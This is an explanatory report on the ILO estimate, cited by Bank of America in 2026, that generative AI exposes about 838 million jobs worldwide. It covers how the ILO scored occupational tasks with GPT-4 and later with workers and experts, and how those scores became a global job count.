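# Bank of America's estimate that generative AI affects 838 million jobs

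## What Bank of America reported in spring 2026

In spring 2026, Bank of America economists reported that about one in four jobs worldwide is exposed to generative artificial intelligence (AI). Press accounts put the number at 838 million. The estimate comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, not the bank. The ILO had published it a year earlier in a study with a Polish research institute. The bank's economists interpreted it in a mostly reassuring way, expecting AI to change many jobs but eliminate comparatively few.

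Some coverage gave a different impression. The website Parameter wrote that generative AI "threatens approximately 838 million positions across the globe". Whether that paraphrase is fair depends on the meaning of "exposure", which is narrower in this research than in ordinary speech.

### The terms of the claim

Generative AI produces text, images, code or summaries of data when a user asks for them, as UN News explained in *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a familiar example. The estimate covers only generative AI, so it leaves out any effect on employment from other technologies, such as welding robots or the software banks use to flag suspicious card payments.

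The estimate starts from tasks, which are single pieces of work, such as checking a timesheet. An occupation is a kind of work that combines many tasks. A payroll clerk, for example, checks timesheets, calculates deductions, corrects errors and explains payslips. A job is one person's post in an occupation. The ILO's researchers estimated how far generative AI could perform each task, used the results to decide which occupations are exposed, and then worked out how many people those occupations employ. The 838 million is therefore a count of people in exposed occupations. The researchers did not examine individual jobs, so a payroll clerk counts the same whether or not their employer has bought AI software.

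Bank of America Institute's *Adaptability is the new job security* (2026) counts jobs as exposed if "some of their tasks can be done or supported by AI". This definition covers two very different prospects for workers. Economists call it automation when AI does a task in a worker's place, and augmentation when AI does part of a job but the worker is still needed for the rest. An exposed job may have some tasks automated and others augmented, or neither if the employer never adopts the technology. The definition is also fairly broad, since a job can count as exposed even if AI could not do most of it.

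Exposure in this sense refers to what is technically possible. Whether an employer will hand a task to AI also depends on factors such as the price of the software, the consequences of mistakes and any legal requirement for a human decision. An exposure figure also does not include a timeline. Parameter wrote of threats, but noted that the bank did not project when exposure might turn into job losses.

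The ILO was founded in 1919 and brings together governments, employers and workers' organisations to set labour standards. It also compiles the worldwide employment statistics that a global count of this kind needs. Its researchers developed their first method for measuring exposure to generative AI in 2023. They published the refined version that the bank used on 20 May 2025, together with Poland's National Research Institute (NASK). The ILO's announcement, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, described transformation of jobs, rather than replacement, as the most likely outcome.

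The ILO had offered this reassuring reading before the bank did, reasoning that few jobs consist entirely of tasks that current AI can automate. But it also warned, UN News reported, that partial automation could leave workers with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less security, even if their jobs survive. The ILO cautioned that low exposure does not mean low risk, because even a small amount of automation can do real damage where labour protections are weak.

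### From the April report to the public version

In early March, Bank of America's economists argued that AI was more likely to create new kinds of jobs than simply eliminate existing ones, according to PYMNTS's *BofA Economists See AI Creating New Types of Jobs*. Predictions of disruption from AI had recently shaken the stock market.

The report with the global estimate followed on 28 April from BofA Global Research, the bank's research department. A *Fortune* article of 4 May, *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (Lichtenberg, 2026), quoted the economists as writing that the "Armageddon narrative" about AI "sits uneasily with both economic theory and the evidence so far". Much of their case rested on earlier technologies that had eliminated some kinds of work and created others. Their one large reservation was that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with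 little supervision, could prove more disruptive than AI tools that help a worker with one task at a time.

That same month, two of the department's economists, Benson Wu and Nick Stenner, discussed their "recent report" in the BofA Global Research podcast *Why we believe AI reshapes work more so than it reduces overall payrolls* (2026). The podcast's description does not name or date the report, but the subject and argument match those of the 28 April report, so Wu and Stenner were probably among its main authors. According to the description, the report they discussed is part of a longer series by the economics team on the effects of AI.

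On 14 May the Bank of America Institute published its own version for the public. Its title, "Adaptability is the new job security", was a line Lichtenberg had already quoted from the conclusion of the April report. The named contributors are Lynelle Huskey, an analyst at the Institute, and Vanessa Cook, a content strategist there. They list ten BofA Global Research economists as sources, including Wu, Stenner and Claudio Irigoyen, whom BofA Global Research's *Must Read Research* identifies as the department's head of global economics.

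BofA Global Research is part of the bank's global markets business, which trades securities, and its analysts write mainly for investors. Bank of America Institute describes itself as a think tank and often uses the bank's customer records. *The Institute Employment Report* (2026), which it published eight days before the AI report, estimated April job growth from payroll data in customers' deposit accounts.

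According to a disclaimer at the end of the AI report, the opinions in it belong to the Institute and the named authors and "are not the product of the BofA Global Research department", whose views may differ. But the text attributes many judgements to BofA Global Research. The best guide is to treat those judgements as summaries of what the department's economists think, and unattributed opinions as the Institute's own. The exposure figures come from the ILO, which the Institute credits in the text, in a footnote and beneath its charts. The report also contains some original material from the bank, including a survey of its stock analysts, but none of it is used in the global count.

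### 838 million or 840 million

None of these public documents from the bank contains the number 838 million. The Institute wrote "up to 840 million". The web page that introduces its report, by Huskey and Cook (2026), and the podcast's description have only percentages. Lichtenberg, who quoted the April report directly, wrote "roughly 840 million". The number 838 million appears in second-hand accounts, namely Parameter's article and AllMind's *Almost a quarter of jobs worldwide could be exposed to AI*, an automated digest of another outlet's story. Both credit Bank of America without naming the document.

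| Account | Jobs exposed worldwide | Share of all jobs | Share in high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN News, May 2025 | no count | one in four | 34% |
| Lichtenberg, 4 May 2026 | roughly 840 million | about one in four | 33% |
| BofA Global Research podcast, May 2026 | no count | about one-quarter | no figure |
| Bank of America Institute, 14 May 2026 | up to 840 million | 24% | 33.5% |
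| Parameter, undated | approximately 838 million | nearly 25% | 33.5% |
| AllMind, undated | roughly 838 million | about one in four | 33.5% |

The April report is the most likely source, though no public document confirms it. The figures of 838 million and 840 million are almost certainly the same estimate, rounded differently. The Institute's chart divides exposed employment into four classes, from low exposure to highest, and their worldwide shares add up to 23.8%. The Institute rounded that to 24% in its text, and 838 million rounded to the nearest ten million is 840 million. The economists evidently also had more detailed figures, since the Institute cites them as the source for a count of about 442 million exposed jobs in Asia and the Pacific.

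The 24% already includes every class in the chart, down to occupations with low exposure, so the 840 million is best read as the total number of jobs in occupations where the ILO found enough exposure to put them in one of the four classes. The words "up to" could wrongly suggest that it is the top of a range of forecasts, with a smaller number as the expected result.

### Where exposure is highest

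In high-income economies, 33.5% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, compared with about 11% in low-income ones. The Bank of America Institute attributes the difference to the larger amount of non-routine cognitive work in richer economies, such as analysis and writing that follow no fixed procedure. The bank's economists think those economies are better placed to gain in productivity from AI, but that the firms furthest ahead with the technology could take a disproportionate share of the gains.

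Europe and Central Asia have the highest share of exposed jobs, 31.7%, but Asia and the Pacific, at 22%, has the largest number because it has so many workers. Its 442 million exposed jobs are about half of the global total. The economists pointed this out because percentages alone can make AI look like a concern mainly for wealthy countries.

Within countries, women and younger workers are more exposed than men and older workers. For women, the Institute cites the ILO, which attributes the difference largely to the number of women in administrative work. For younger workers, the Institute cites no source but gives reasons, including that they more often hold jobs with tasks that AI can automate. Lichtenberg's account of the April report adds highly educated workers and says all three groups are more exposed because they are concentrated in office work that depends on language. Earlier waves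 of automation, by contrast, mainly affected workers who specialised in routine tasks.

The bank's economists cited a second pair of ILO figures to show that exposure need not mean elimination. Generative AI could augment 13% of jobs worldwide, or 427 million, and could automate only 2.3%, or 75 million. The two groups total about 502 million jobs, far fewer than 838 million, and the Institute does not explain the discrepancy.

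The dates of the figures largely explain this. The Institute credits the ILO's 2025 study beneath its chart. But the same estimates, including the same breakdown by countries' income, appear in Portuguese-language ILO slides that ParlAmericas, a network of parliaments in the Americas, had on file by April 2024. The 13% and the 2.3% must therefore be older than the refined measure of 2025, and they appear to come from the ILO's first measure, of 2023. Subtracting the 75 million from the 838 million to find how many workers AI will merely assist mixes the results of two different methods.

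## How the ILO scores occupations for exposure to generative AI

The ILO's 2023 and 2025 indexes use the same basic procedure to measure exposure. Researchers score every task in an occupation from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could automate it, then average those scores to get the occupation's exposure score. They also measure how much the scores vary between tasks, because an occupation in which AI could do every task moderately well can have the same average as one in which it could do half the tasks and none of the rest. The indexes differ mainly in who scored the tasks and how the researchers then sorted the occupations.

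### Scoring tasks with GPT-4

In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025) of the ILO describe how they built the 2023 index. The article is a journal version of the paper in which the ILO first published the index.

The ILO started from ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. It has ten major groups, such as managers and clerical support workers, and divides them in stages into 436 occupations. The official documentation lists 4 to 14 tasks for nearly all of these occupations. The total is 3,123 tasks, or about seven per occupation.

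A program sent the tasks one at a time to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Each request told GPT-4 to answer as a specialist in skills and AI, gave the occupation's code and stated whether the job was in a high-income or a low-income country. It then asked for "a score of potential automation of this task with GPT technology". GPT-4 had to reply with a single number and a short justification. The whole project took about 25,000 requests and used about $600 of research credit from OpenAI. According to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief on exposure measures, this approach is attractive partly because it is inexpensive and researchers can easily repeat the scoring when a better model appears.

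Before the scoring, the researchers checked how well GPT-4 knew the classification. They had it define each occupation, and its definitions largely matched the official ones. They also had it write ten typical tasks for every occupation and scored those as well. GPT-4's tasks tended to score higher than the official ones, which the researchers attributed to their more generic wording. The index uses the official tasks because they belong to the same classification as the ILO's employment statistics, except for the armed forces, where the classification lists no tasks and the researchers used GPT-4's. They dropped six catch-all occupations that have no task list, such as "services managers not elsewhere classified".

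The scores for high-income and low-income countries were so similar that the authors kept only the high-income set. They then averaged the task scores for each occupation, counting every task equally. Ideally, a task that fills most of the week would count for more than one done once a month, but the surveys available worldwide aren't detailed enough to show how workers divide their time.

The request did not define what a score means. A score is a rating on a scale whose only fixed points are its ends, so a score of 0.6 does not measure the share of a task that AI could complete, the time it would save or the probability that an employer will automate the task. The ILO classed scores below 0.25 as very low, those from 0.25 to 0.5 as low, those from 0.5 to 0.75 as medium and those above 0.75 as high. On these bands, 82% of clerical tasks had medium or high exposure, compared with less than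 30% of tasks in every other major occupational group.

### A worked example: primary school teachers

The article prints scores for five of the official tasks of a primary school teacher, with GPT-4's reasons.

| Task | Score | GPT-4's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing lesson plans | 0.60 | AI can help draft plans, but the teacher's knowledge of the pupils still matters |
| Teaching children individually and in groups | 0.30 | AI can supply materials, but children need a teacher's presence and emotional connection |
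| Maintaining discipline and good working habits | 0.15 | Discipline depends on human interaction and physical presence |
| Planning and running sports, concerts and excursions | 0.25 | AI can suggest ideas but cannot run the activities |
| Taking part in staff meetings | 0.15 | AI can help with agendas and summaries but cannot replace discussion between colleagues |

The five scores add up to 1.45, so their mean is 0.29, near the bottom of the low band.

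The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from that mean. Lesson planning is 0.31 above it, teaching is 0.01 above, activities are 0.04 below, and discipline and meetings are each 0.14 below. The average of the squared differences is 0.0274, and its square root is about 0.17. Some statistical software divides by four instead of five, which gives 0.19. Most of the spread comes from lesson planning.

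These are not the official figures for teachers, because five of the ten tasks on the full list have no printed scores. Those five include marking homework and grading tests, which might well score higher than keeping order in a classroom.

The example also shows how much the average depends on choices made before any scoring, such as weighting the tasks equally. If teaching filled 60% of the week and the other four tasks 10% each, the average would barely move, because the score for teaching is already close to the mean. If lesson planning filled half the week and the other tasks shared the rest equally, the average would rise to 0.41. The wording of the tasks matters too. The article prints five of the tasks that GPT-4 wrote for the same occupation, and their mean is also 0.41. The two sets do not match task for task, so the comparison is loose, but the difference from the example's equal-weight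 average is large given that the article's bands are only 0.25 wide.

GPT-4 was asked about automation, but its reason for the highest score in the table, 0.60, describes AI as an aid to a teacher who remains in charge. The score therefore seems to reflect both replacement and assistance. The ILO's researchers had to separate the two afterwards, using the pattern of scores across the occupation.

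### Why consistent scores need not be accurate

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the authors picked five tasks at random and had GPT-4 score each one 100 times. Cutting, washing, tinting and waving hair averaged 0.06, and operating equipment that cleans metal parts averaged 0.11. Recording information on patients' health averaged 0.64. Verifying financial documents and maintaining library records both averaged 0.73. The standard deviation was between 0.03 and 0.05 for every task, so a single run gives nearly the same score as the average of 100 runs.

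In another test, GPT-4 scored more than 7,500 job titles from national surveys without seeing any task lists. These scores were close to the averages of the task scores.

Both tests compare GPT-4 with itself, so they show that chance plays little part in the scores but would not reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time. The authors also read through the scores for errors and found no consistent bias towards high or low scores. As expected, typing scored high and tasks that need manual dexterity scored low. Some scores still look odd. GPT-4 gave 0.80 to photocopying and faxing documents and to addressing envelopes by hand, which are physical actions that a language model cannot perform. One could argue that email makes these tasks unnecessary, but that is different from AI being able to do them.

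Comparing GPT-4's scores with human judgement is a better test. For this, the ILO authors relied on *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study of American jobs by Eloundou and others, and called the match it found between GPT-4 and human experts remarkable. *Nine Raters, One Index*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), puts the agreement in that study at 66% across 2,087 work activities, so GPT-4's ratings were far from interchangeable with the experts' ratings.

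Henseke and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on the model. They gave nine models from three companies the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupational group and asked to what extent AI could save at least a quarter of the time each task takes. Repeated runs of one model ranked the tasks almost identically, much as in the ILO's test. Rankings from different models were also fairly similar, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the level of the scores differed so much that the share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

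Models do not always differ this much. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models scored about 17,900 tasks from the US occupational database, and each gave a zero to between 42.8% and 43.9% of them. Henseke and colleagues explain why such agreement is limited as evidence. Language models learn from much the same text, including years of articles and reports predicting which jobs AI will change. If those predictions are exaggerated, every model may score the same tasks too high, and the error would remain in the average and not show up when the scores are compared.

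In the 2023 index, the ranking of occupations is more reliable than any single score. Clerical work is very probably more exposed than hairdressing. It is much less certain whether a particular occupation belongs above or below a fixed cutoff, and the ILO's classification depended on such cutoffs.

### Automation, augmentation and "the big unknown"

Gmyrek and colleagues used the mean and the standard deviation together to divide occupations into classes. Writing *m* for the mean of an occupation's task scores and *s* for their standard deviation, the rules were:

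- **Automation potential:** *m* > 0.6 and *m* − *s* > 0.5
- **Augmentation potential:** *m* < 0.4 and *m* + *s* > 0.5

The automation rule selects occupations in which nearly all tasks are exposed. Its second condition requires the mean score minus one standard deviation to be above 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, because a few very high scores could produce a high mean even if AI could not do the other tasks. If the scores follow a bell curve, at least about five in six tasks in a qualifying occupation score above 0.5. An occupation with a mean of 0.65 passes if its standard deviation is below 0.15.

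The augmentation class covers the reverse case. Most of the tasks score low, so the job still requires a person, but the scores vary enough for some tasks to pass the midpoint. If the scores follow a bell curve, this can be as few as one task in six. Since the average occupation has about seven official tasks, a single exposed task may sometimes be enough to put an occupation in the class, which is a smaller change to the work than the word "augmentation" can suggest.

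On the five printed scores, primary school teachers would fall into neither class. Their mean of 0.29 is below 0.4, but adding the standard deviation of 0.17 gives only 0.46. Scores for the five missing tasks could change this. GPT-4 could plausibly have given 0.60 to the two marking and grading tasks. If it gave 0.15 to the other three, the mean for all ten would be 0.31 and the standard deviation about 0.20, for a total of 0.51, and all primary school teachers would count as having augmentation potential.

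The authors left the space between means of 0.4 and 0.6 empty so that small errors would not move an occupation straight from augmentation to automation. That gap is easily wide enough to absorb the random variation in their repeat runs. It seems narrower compared with the British results, where the average exposure of all jobs ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 depending on the model.

Many occupations fell between the automation and augmentation classes and were left unclassified. The authors call them "the big unknown" and say their task scores generally have a high mean and a high standard deviation. AI could do a large part of such a job, but some tasks would remain difficult for it, and the scores can't be used to tell whether an employer would keep the worker for those tasks or give those tasks to someone else. The authors thought better AI could push these occupations towards either class,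 but that they were more likely to develop into new occupations. The group contained about one in six of the world's workers, more than the automation and augmentation classes combined.

A fourth group, with low means and little spread, counted as not affected.

*Disruption without Dividend?*, a joint ILO and World Bank paper (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), cites US research by Hampole and others, which found that demand for workers falls as the average exposure of their tasks rises, but increases when exposure varies more between tasks. One would expect this if workers can move their effort to the tasks that AI does badly. The research supports using both the average and the variation to score occupations, but it does not show that 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are the right cutoffs.

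### The 2025 revision

The 2025 index, the source of the 838 million, keeps the combination of mean and standard deviation but starts from much more detailed information.

The 2026 paper describes nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national classification of occupations, which the Polish authorities update regularly. These are individual tasks, although UN News called them job descriptions. Each belongs to an occupation in ISCO-08, so the results can still be linked to employment statistics around the world. Each ISCO occupation has almost 70 tasks on average, compared with about seven in the 2023 index, so a single odd score has far less influence.

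In 2023, GPT-4 alone scored the tasks. For the revision, the researchers combined a survey of 1,640 workers from all the major occupational groups with expert checks and predictions from AI models. The survey averaged fewer than four workers for each of the 436 occupations, so the models probably supplied much of the detail.

The researchers then sorted occupations into six classes. Four of them, called gradients, make up the exposed group.

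| Class | Typical exposure | Differences between task scores | Counted as exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Exposed | Very low | Small | No |
| Minimal Exposure | Low, with some tasks of moderate potential | Some | No |
| Gradient 1 | Low | Large | Yes |
| Gradient 2 | Moderate | Mixed | Yes |
| Gradient 3 | Significant | Large | Yes |
| Gradient 4 | Highest | Small | Yes |

According to Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, Gradients 1 and 2 lean towards augmentation. Their examples include psychologists, office managers and public relations specialists. Automation becomes a greater risk in Gradient 3, and Gradient 4 is close to the old automation class. Most Gradient 4 occupations are either clerical or specialised and highly digital, such as finance and insurance agents.

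A note to Bank of America Institute's chart misleadingly says that low task variability means most tasks in a job are alike because they are repetitive and predictable. In the ILO's method, the term describes how much the tasks' exposure scores differ, not how varied the work is. In the 2023 index, GPT-4 scored taking dictation, classifying information by code and responding to enquiries at 0.80 each. A clerk's job made up of only these three tasks would have zero task variability, even though the tasks are different.

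The revision mainly fixed the problem of the "big unknown", the occupations in the middle that the researchers had left aside. It replaced two separate groups with a scale of classes, so a job can now be rated moderately exposed without a judgment about whether AI will replace or assist the person who does it. As a result, the total also mixes very different cases, since a psychologist and a data entry clerk can both count as exposed.

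Adding workers and experts also made the index less dependent on one model's ratings. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler write that the scores reflect the "perceived technical feasibility" of automation, meaning they record what people and models judge AI could do with a task, not the results of testing it. The ILO warns in its brief that workers know their own jobs well but often misjudge technology because they fear it or have little experience of it. It also warns that models' ratings of their own abilities may be too high, because they repeat the optimism in their training text, and that few studies check results across several models. Combining these sources helps most where their errors differ, because it does little to correct errors that workers, experts and models all share.

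There is some independent evidence that the new scores rank occupations sensibly. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler compared them with an OECD survey that asks adults about their work, in the seven countries with sufficiently detailed data. People in occupations with higher exposure reported using computers more and doing less routine manual work, which fits a technology that handles digital material and can't do physical tasks. The pattern was less consistent in a broader comparison across 46 countries, where computer use dipped and manual work rose in Gradient 4. The researchers attribute this to clerical jobs that include physical tasks such as handling documents. As with photocopying in the 2023 index, some office work may be harder to automate in practice than its score suggests.

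The revised index keeps two further assumptions from 2023. One is that an occupation involves much the same tasks everywhere. Most exposure measures use task lists from the United States. The revised index replaced a generic international list with a detailed Polish one, but a shop assistant in Guinea-Bissau may still do rather different work from one in Poland.

The other assumption is that tasks stay as they are. The ILO's brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who cleaned type bars and repaired ribbon mechanisms. They lost their jobs because offices replaced typewriters with computers, even though no machine ever did the repairs. An index like the ILO's would have correctly given those tasks low scores, but the scores would not have predicted the job losses.

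### Whether the 2023 scores are an upper bound

Gmyrek and colleagues thought their 2023 scores were probably "estimating the upper bound of exposure to GPT", meaning that true exposure was likely lower. The small automation figure the bank cites comes from that index. It is very reassuring if it is still an upper bound, but less so if advances in AI have since pushed exposure above it.

Several of the authors' reasons concern obstacles to using a capable technology. The request to GPT-4 left out the price of the technology relative to wages, and access to finance, digital skills, electricity and the internet. Applying the high-income scores to the whole world also hid the greater obstacles in poorer countries. These reasons remain sound, but the obstacles limit how much work employers will automate, not how much is exposed in the ILO's sense.

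Another reason to suspect that the 2023 figures overstate exposure is that individual jobs within an occupation differ. The scores describe a standard set of tasks, but one bookkeeper may spend the day on data entry and another on difficult clients. The authors cite earlier automation research in which accounting for such differences lowered occupations' scores. This concern remains even as AI improves.

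For their remaining reason, the authors argued that technology experts tend to exaggerate what machines can do, and that GPT-4 probably acquired the same bias from the research it was trained on. Their example was garment making, which earlier studies had rated as easy to automate. People still do the sewing, because soft fabric is hard for machines to handle. The example is a fair warning about forecasts, but it applies less to generative AI, because the difficulty in sewing is physical and GPT-4 already gave low scores to tasks that need dexterity.

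Experts underestimated AI progress on the short-term questions, since settled, of a 2022 forecasting tournament that the authors cited as evidence of experts' optimism. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress AI went on to make on four tests of ability. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given it 9.7%. The specialists had given an 8.6% chance to one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The same group was too optimistic about green technology, however. Mathematics tests are also very different from office work, and the authors' claim was chiefly about using AI at full scale in workplaces. Still, the tournament no longer supports the idea that experts overestimate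 AI. The ILO's brief likewise notes that the experts behind a well-known 2017 study of automation underestimated generative AI because they expected most creative and non-routine mental work to stay beyond AI.

The age of the scores is a bigger problem for the upper bound than any of this. The authors scored what GPT-4 and similar technology could do and did not try to predict later progress. They expected better AI to put more jobs in both of their main classes, so they did not present the scores as a ceiling for all future systems. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that the most widely cited American scores also describe a language model from early 2023, and that other researchers often leave out this limitation when they reuse the scores.

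In 2023, GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time, whereas agentic systems can now browse the web and use office software. Bank of America Institute reports that some observers are concerned that earlier estimates were too conservative because they relied on older models.

The best evidence so far suggests that new scoring would not simply show much higher exposure across the board. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven recent models score 18,796 occupation-task combinations from the US database. They told the models to assume an up-to-date agentic system that could browse the web and use standard office software, but had no special connection to an employer's internal systems. They then compared the scores with the labels GPT-4 produced in 2023 for the *GPTs are GPTs* study.

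The result depended on how they counted tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software that nobody has yet built. When they counted only tasks that the AI system could speed up directly, they found more exposed workers than in 2023, but they found fewer when they also gave half credit to tasks that would need extra software, as the 2023 study had done. So the newer assessment finds more work that AI can speed up directly, but less that it could speed up with extra software. The lower count may be partly because Mouchel and colleagues had adjusted the scores towards actual use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and most tasks show no recorded use.

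These results are American and come from a different scoring system, so they cannot be used to estimate how much the ILO's 2023 scores would change. But they make it hard to keep treating those scores as an upper bound on what AI can do. It is easier to defend the scores as an upper bound on the effect that tools like GPT-4 could have had on employment at the time, because practical obstacles would have limited that effect.

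Under the 2023 rules, better AI could also reduce the number of jobs classed as open to augmentation, even though more of the work in those jobs had become exposed. In the ten-task version of the teacher example, the mean score is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.20. If better AI raised every score by 0.10, the mean would rise to 0.41 and the standard deviation would stay the same. Teachers would then be above the 0.4 limit for augmentation and would move into the big unknown. In the 2025 index, higher scores would normally move an occupation towards a higher gradient, and it would remain in the exposed total.

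## How the scores become 838 million jobs

To turn the index into a number of jobs, the ILO needed to know how many people in each country work in the exposed occupations. Dividing that number by total employment gives the exposed share. Each occupation has the same score in every country, so the shares differ only because countries have different mixes of occupations. The share is higher in a country with many clerks than in one made up mostly of small farmers.

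Most of the information comes from labour force surveys, in which statistical offices ask a sample of households who is working and what they do. These surveys count people who work for themselves as employed, so the 838 million "jobs" may include those of self-employed taxi drivers.

The estimate counts either all the jobs in an occupation or none of them, so the total is sensitive to how the index classes a few very large occupations. Shop sales assistants, whom the 2025 index counts as exposed, make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, according to Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler. The average exposed share in low-income countries is only about 11%, so in a country like Guinea-Bissau a slightly lower score for this one occupation could remove a large part of the country's exposed total. If shop assistants were 5% of workers worldwide, a lower score alone could cut the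 global count by about 176 million jobs.

### How the ILO filled the gaps in 2023

Many countries lack surveys detailed enough to separate all 436 occupations. Some record only broader groups, and others have no usable data on occupations. Gmyrek and colleagues explain how they handled these gaps when estimating employment for the 2023 index.

Codes in the international classification have up to four digits, and each extra digit narrows the group. Code 4 covers all clerical support workers, for example, while code 4411 covers only library clerks. The researchers had four-digit data for 59 countries and used progressively broader levels to cover the rest.

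| Most detailed data on occupations | Categories at this level | Countries added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 436 | 59 | 59 |
| Three digits | 130 | 38 | 97 |
| Two digits | 43 | 25 | 122 |
| One digit | 10 | 19 | 141 |
| None | – | 48 | 189 |

They started with the 59 countries that had full detail: eight low-income, 24 lower-middle-income, 19 upper-middle-income and eight high-income. For each country they took the latest survey and divided the number of jobs in occupations with automation potential, *A*, by the number of all jobs, *J*. They then averaged these shares within each income group, giving each country a weight equal to its part of the group's total employment, *T*:

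*M* = Σ (*J* ÷ *T*) × (*A* ÷ *J*)

They did the same for augmentation potential. The weighting means large countries dominate the average. Suppose a group has one country with 90 million workers and a 2% share, and another with 10 million workers and a 6% share. The weighted average would be 2.4%, while a simple average would be 4%. To check whether a few extreme countries were distorting the results, the researchers also calculated weighted medians, which were very similar.

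For countries with three-digit data, the researchers used the detailed surveys to work out what share of each three-digit group usually belongs to an automation or augmentation occupation. Suppose that in lower-middle-income countries with full detail, 40% of a certain group of clerks are in occupations with automation potential. If another lower-middle-income country records 200,000 of these clerks but not their exact occupations, the method assigns it 80,000 jobs with automation potential. The researchers repeated this with two-digit and then one-digit data. They used the same approach for the 48 countries with no occupational data, and scaled everything to the ILO's official employment totals for 2021.

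The estimates become less certain as the groups get broader. The one-digit group of clerical support workers contains 29 occupations, including typists and mail carriers. If a country's clerks are mostly mail carriers, but typists are more common in the countries used to calculate the average, the method will overstate how many of that country's jobs AI could automate. These errors can be large for a single country. They partly cancel out when the ILO adds up many countries, but not if countries with poor data differ systematically from those with good data.

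When Gmyrek and colleagues filled the gaps to extend their estimate from 59 countries to the whole world, the ranking of income groups by augmentation potential changed, and low-income countries came last. The article also has small inconsistencies. For example, automation potential in high-income countries is 5.5% of employment in the abstract but 5.1% in the global chart. Gmyrek and colleagues wrote that the exact global numbers "should be read as an indication of a general trend", and they were more confident in the broad finding that augmentation potential far exceeds automation potential.

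### A different method for the 2025 index

The 838 million figure comes from the 2025 index, and it is unclear how closely the ILO followed the earlier procedure. The bank's report and the 2026 ILO–World Bank paper give the resulting shares of employment, but neither explains how the ILO made estimates for countries without detailed data.

In their 2026 paper, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler provide a useful check by applying the same 2025 index to employment data in a different way. They matched each country that lacked detailed data with a similar country that had it, and used that country's exposure figures instead of income-group averages. They chose the closest match by comparing countries' broad mix of occupations, internet use, region, income per person and population.

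The two methods produce similar totals. The 2026 paper puts about 17% of employment in Gradients 1 and 2 and about 8% in Gradients 3 and 4, compared with 16.3% and 7.5% in the ILO's global estimate. The results are also fairly close for high-income countries, at about 32% in the paper and 34% in the ILO's estimate.

The two estimates differ much more on low-income countries, where the paper finds about 15% of employment exposed and the ILO finds 11%, even though both use the same score for each occupation. These countries have too few workers for the difference to change the world total much, but their own figures clearly depend on which countries are used to represent those with missing data.

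The comparison has a large gap because Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler had no detailed survey data for China. The 135 countries they covered had 67% of the world's employment, but less than a third of employment in upper-middle-income countries and in East Asia and the Pacific. A global count still has to include China, so if the ILO also lacked detailed Chinese data in 2025, a substantial part of the 838 million rests on the assumption that people in China's broad occupational groups do much the same jobs as people in those groups elsewhere.

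### From 23.8% to 838 million

Bank of America Institute published the ILO's shares for each of the four exposure levels but not the total number of workers. Parameter reported a count of 838 million jobs. If these are 23.8% of world employment, the total is 838 million ÷ 0.238, or about 3.52 billion. Multiplying this total by each level's share gives the number of jobs at that level.

| Exposure level | Share of world employment | Implied number of jobs |
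|---|---|---|
| Gradient 1 (low exposure) | 7.4% | 261 million |
| Gradient 2 (moderate) | 8.9% | 313 million |
| Gradient 3 (significant) | 4.2% | 148 million |
| Gradient 4 (highest) | 3.3% | 116 million |
| All exposed jobs | 23.8% | 838 million |

More than two-thirds of the exposed jobs are in the lower two levels, where most of an occupation's tasks still depend on people. About one in seven is at the highest level.

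The Institute's chart rounds shares to one decimal place, so the world total could be anywhere from 3.49 to 3.55 billion workers, and the number at the highest level from about 114 to 119 million. The ILO's method is probably a much larger source of uncertainty. A change of one percentage point in the exposed share, which is less than the difference between the two methods for high-income countries, would add or remove 35 million jobs, so the third digit of "838" has little meaning.

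The count also depends on the size of the workforce. If world employment grew by 1% and the mix of occupations stayed the same, the number of exposed jobs would rise by about 8 million without any change in AI. The percentage of jobs exposed is therefore a better measure than the number for comparisons over time.

The other 2.7 billion workers are not all beyond the reach of generative AI, since they include everyone in the Minimal Exposure class.

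The Institute's phrase "up to 840 million" may come from the ILO's description of its own estimate. The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* calls the shares an "upper threshold" for the employment that could be affected if the technology were in full use. As with the 2023 scores, this limit allows for wider use of current AI by employers but not for improvements in what AI can do.

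### Exposed jobs by income group

The Institute's report gives the percentage of jobs that are exposed in each income group, but not the number. Another of its charts gives both the number and the percentage of jobs with augmentation potential, and dividing the first by the second shows roughly how many workers each group has. In high-income countries, for example, the 79 million jobs with augmentation potential are 13.4% of employment, which implies about 590 million workers.

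The world workforce in that chart is about 3.29 billion people, but the 838 million estimate is based on 3.52 billion. Each group's workforce in the table below is therefore 7% larger than in the chart. Multiplying it by the group's exposed share gives the number of exposed jobs.

| Income group | Workers (rough) | Share exposed | Exposed jobs (rough) | Share at Gradient 4 | Jobs at Gradient 4 (rough) |
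|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 630 million | 33.5% | 211 million | 6.2% | 39 million |
| Upper-middle | 1,320 million | 24.7% | 325 million | 3.6% | 47 million |
| Lower-middle | 1,305 million | 19.7% | 257 million | 1.9% | 25 million |
| Low | 270 million | 11.4% | 31 million | 0.5% | 1 million |

The exposed jobs add up to about 824 million, 14 million short of the published total. Some difference is to be expected because employment grows at different rates in different countries, and countries move between income groups as they become richer. The total is close enough to give a fair idea of the proportions.

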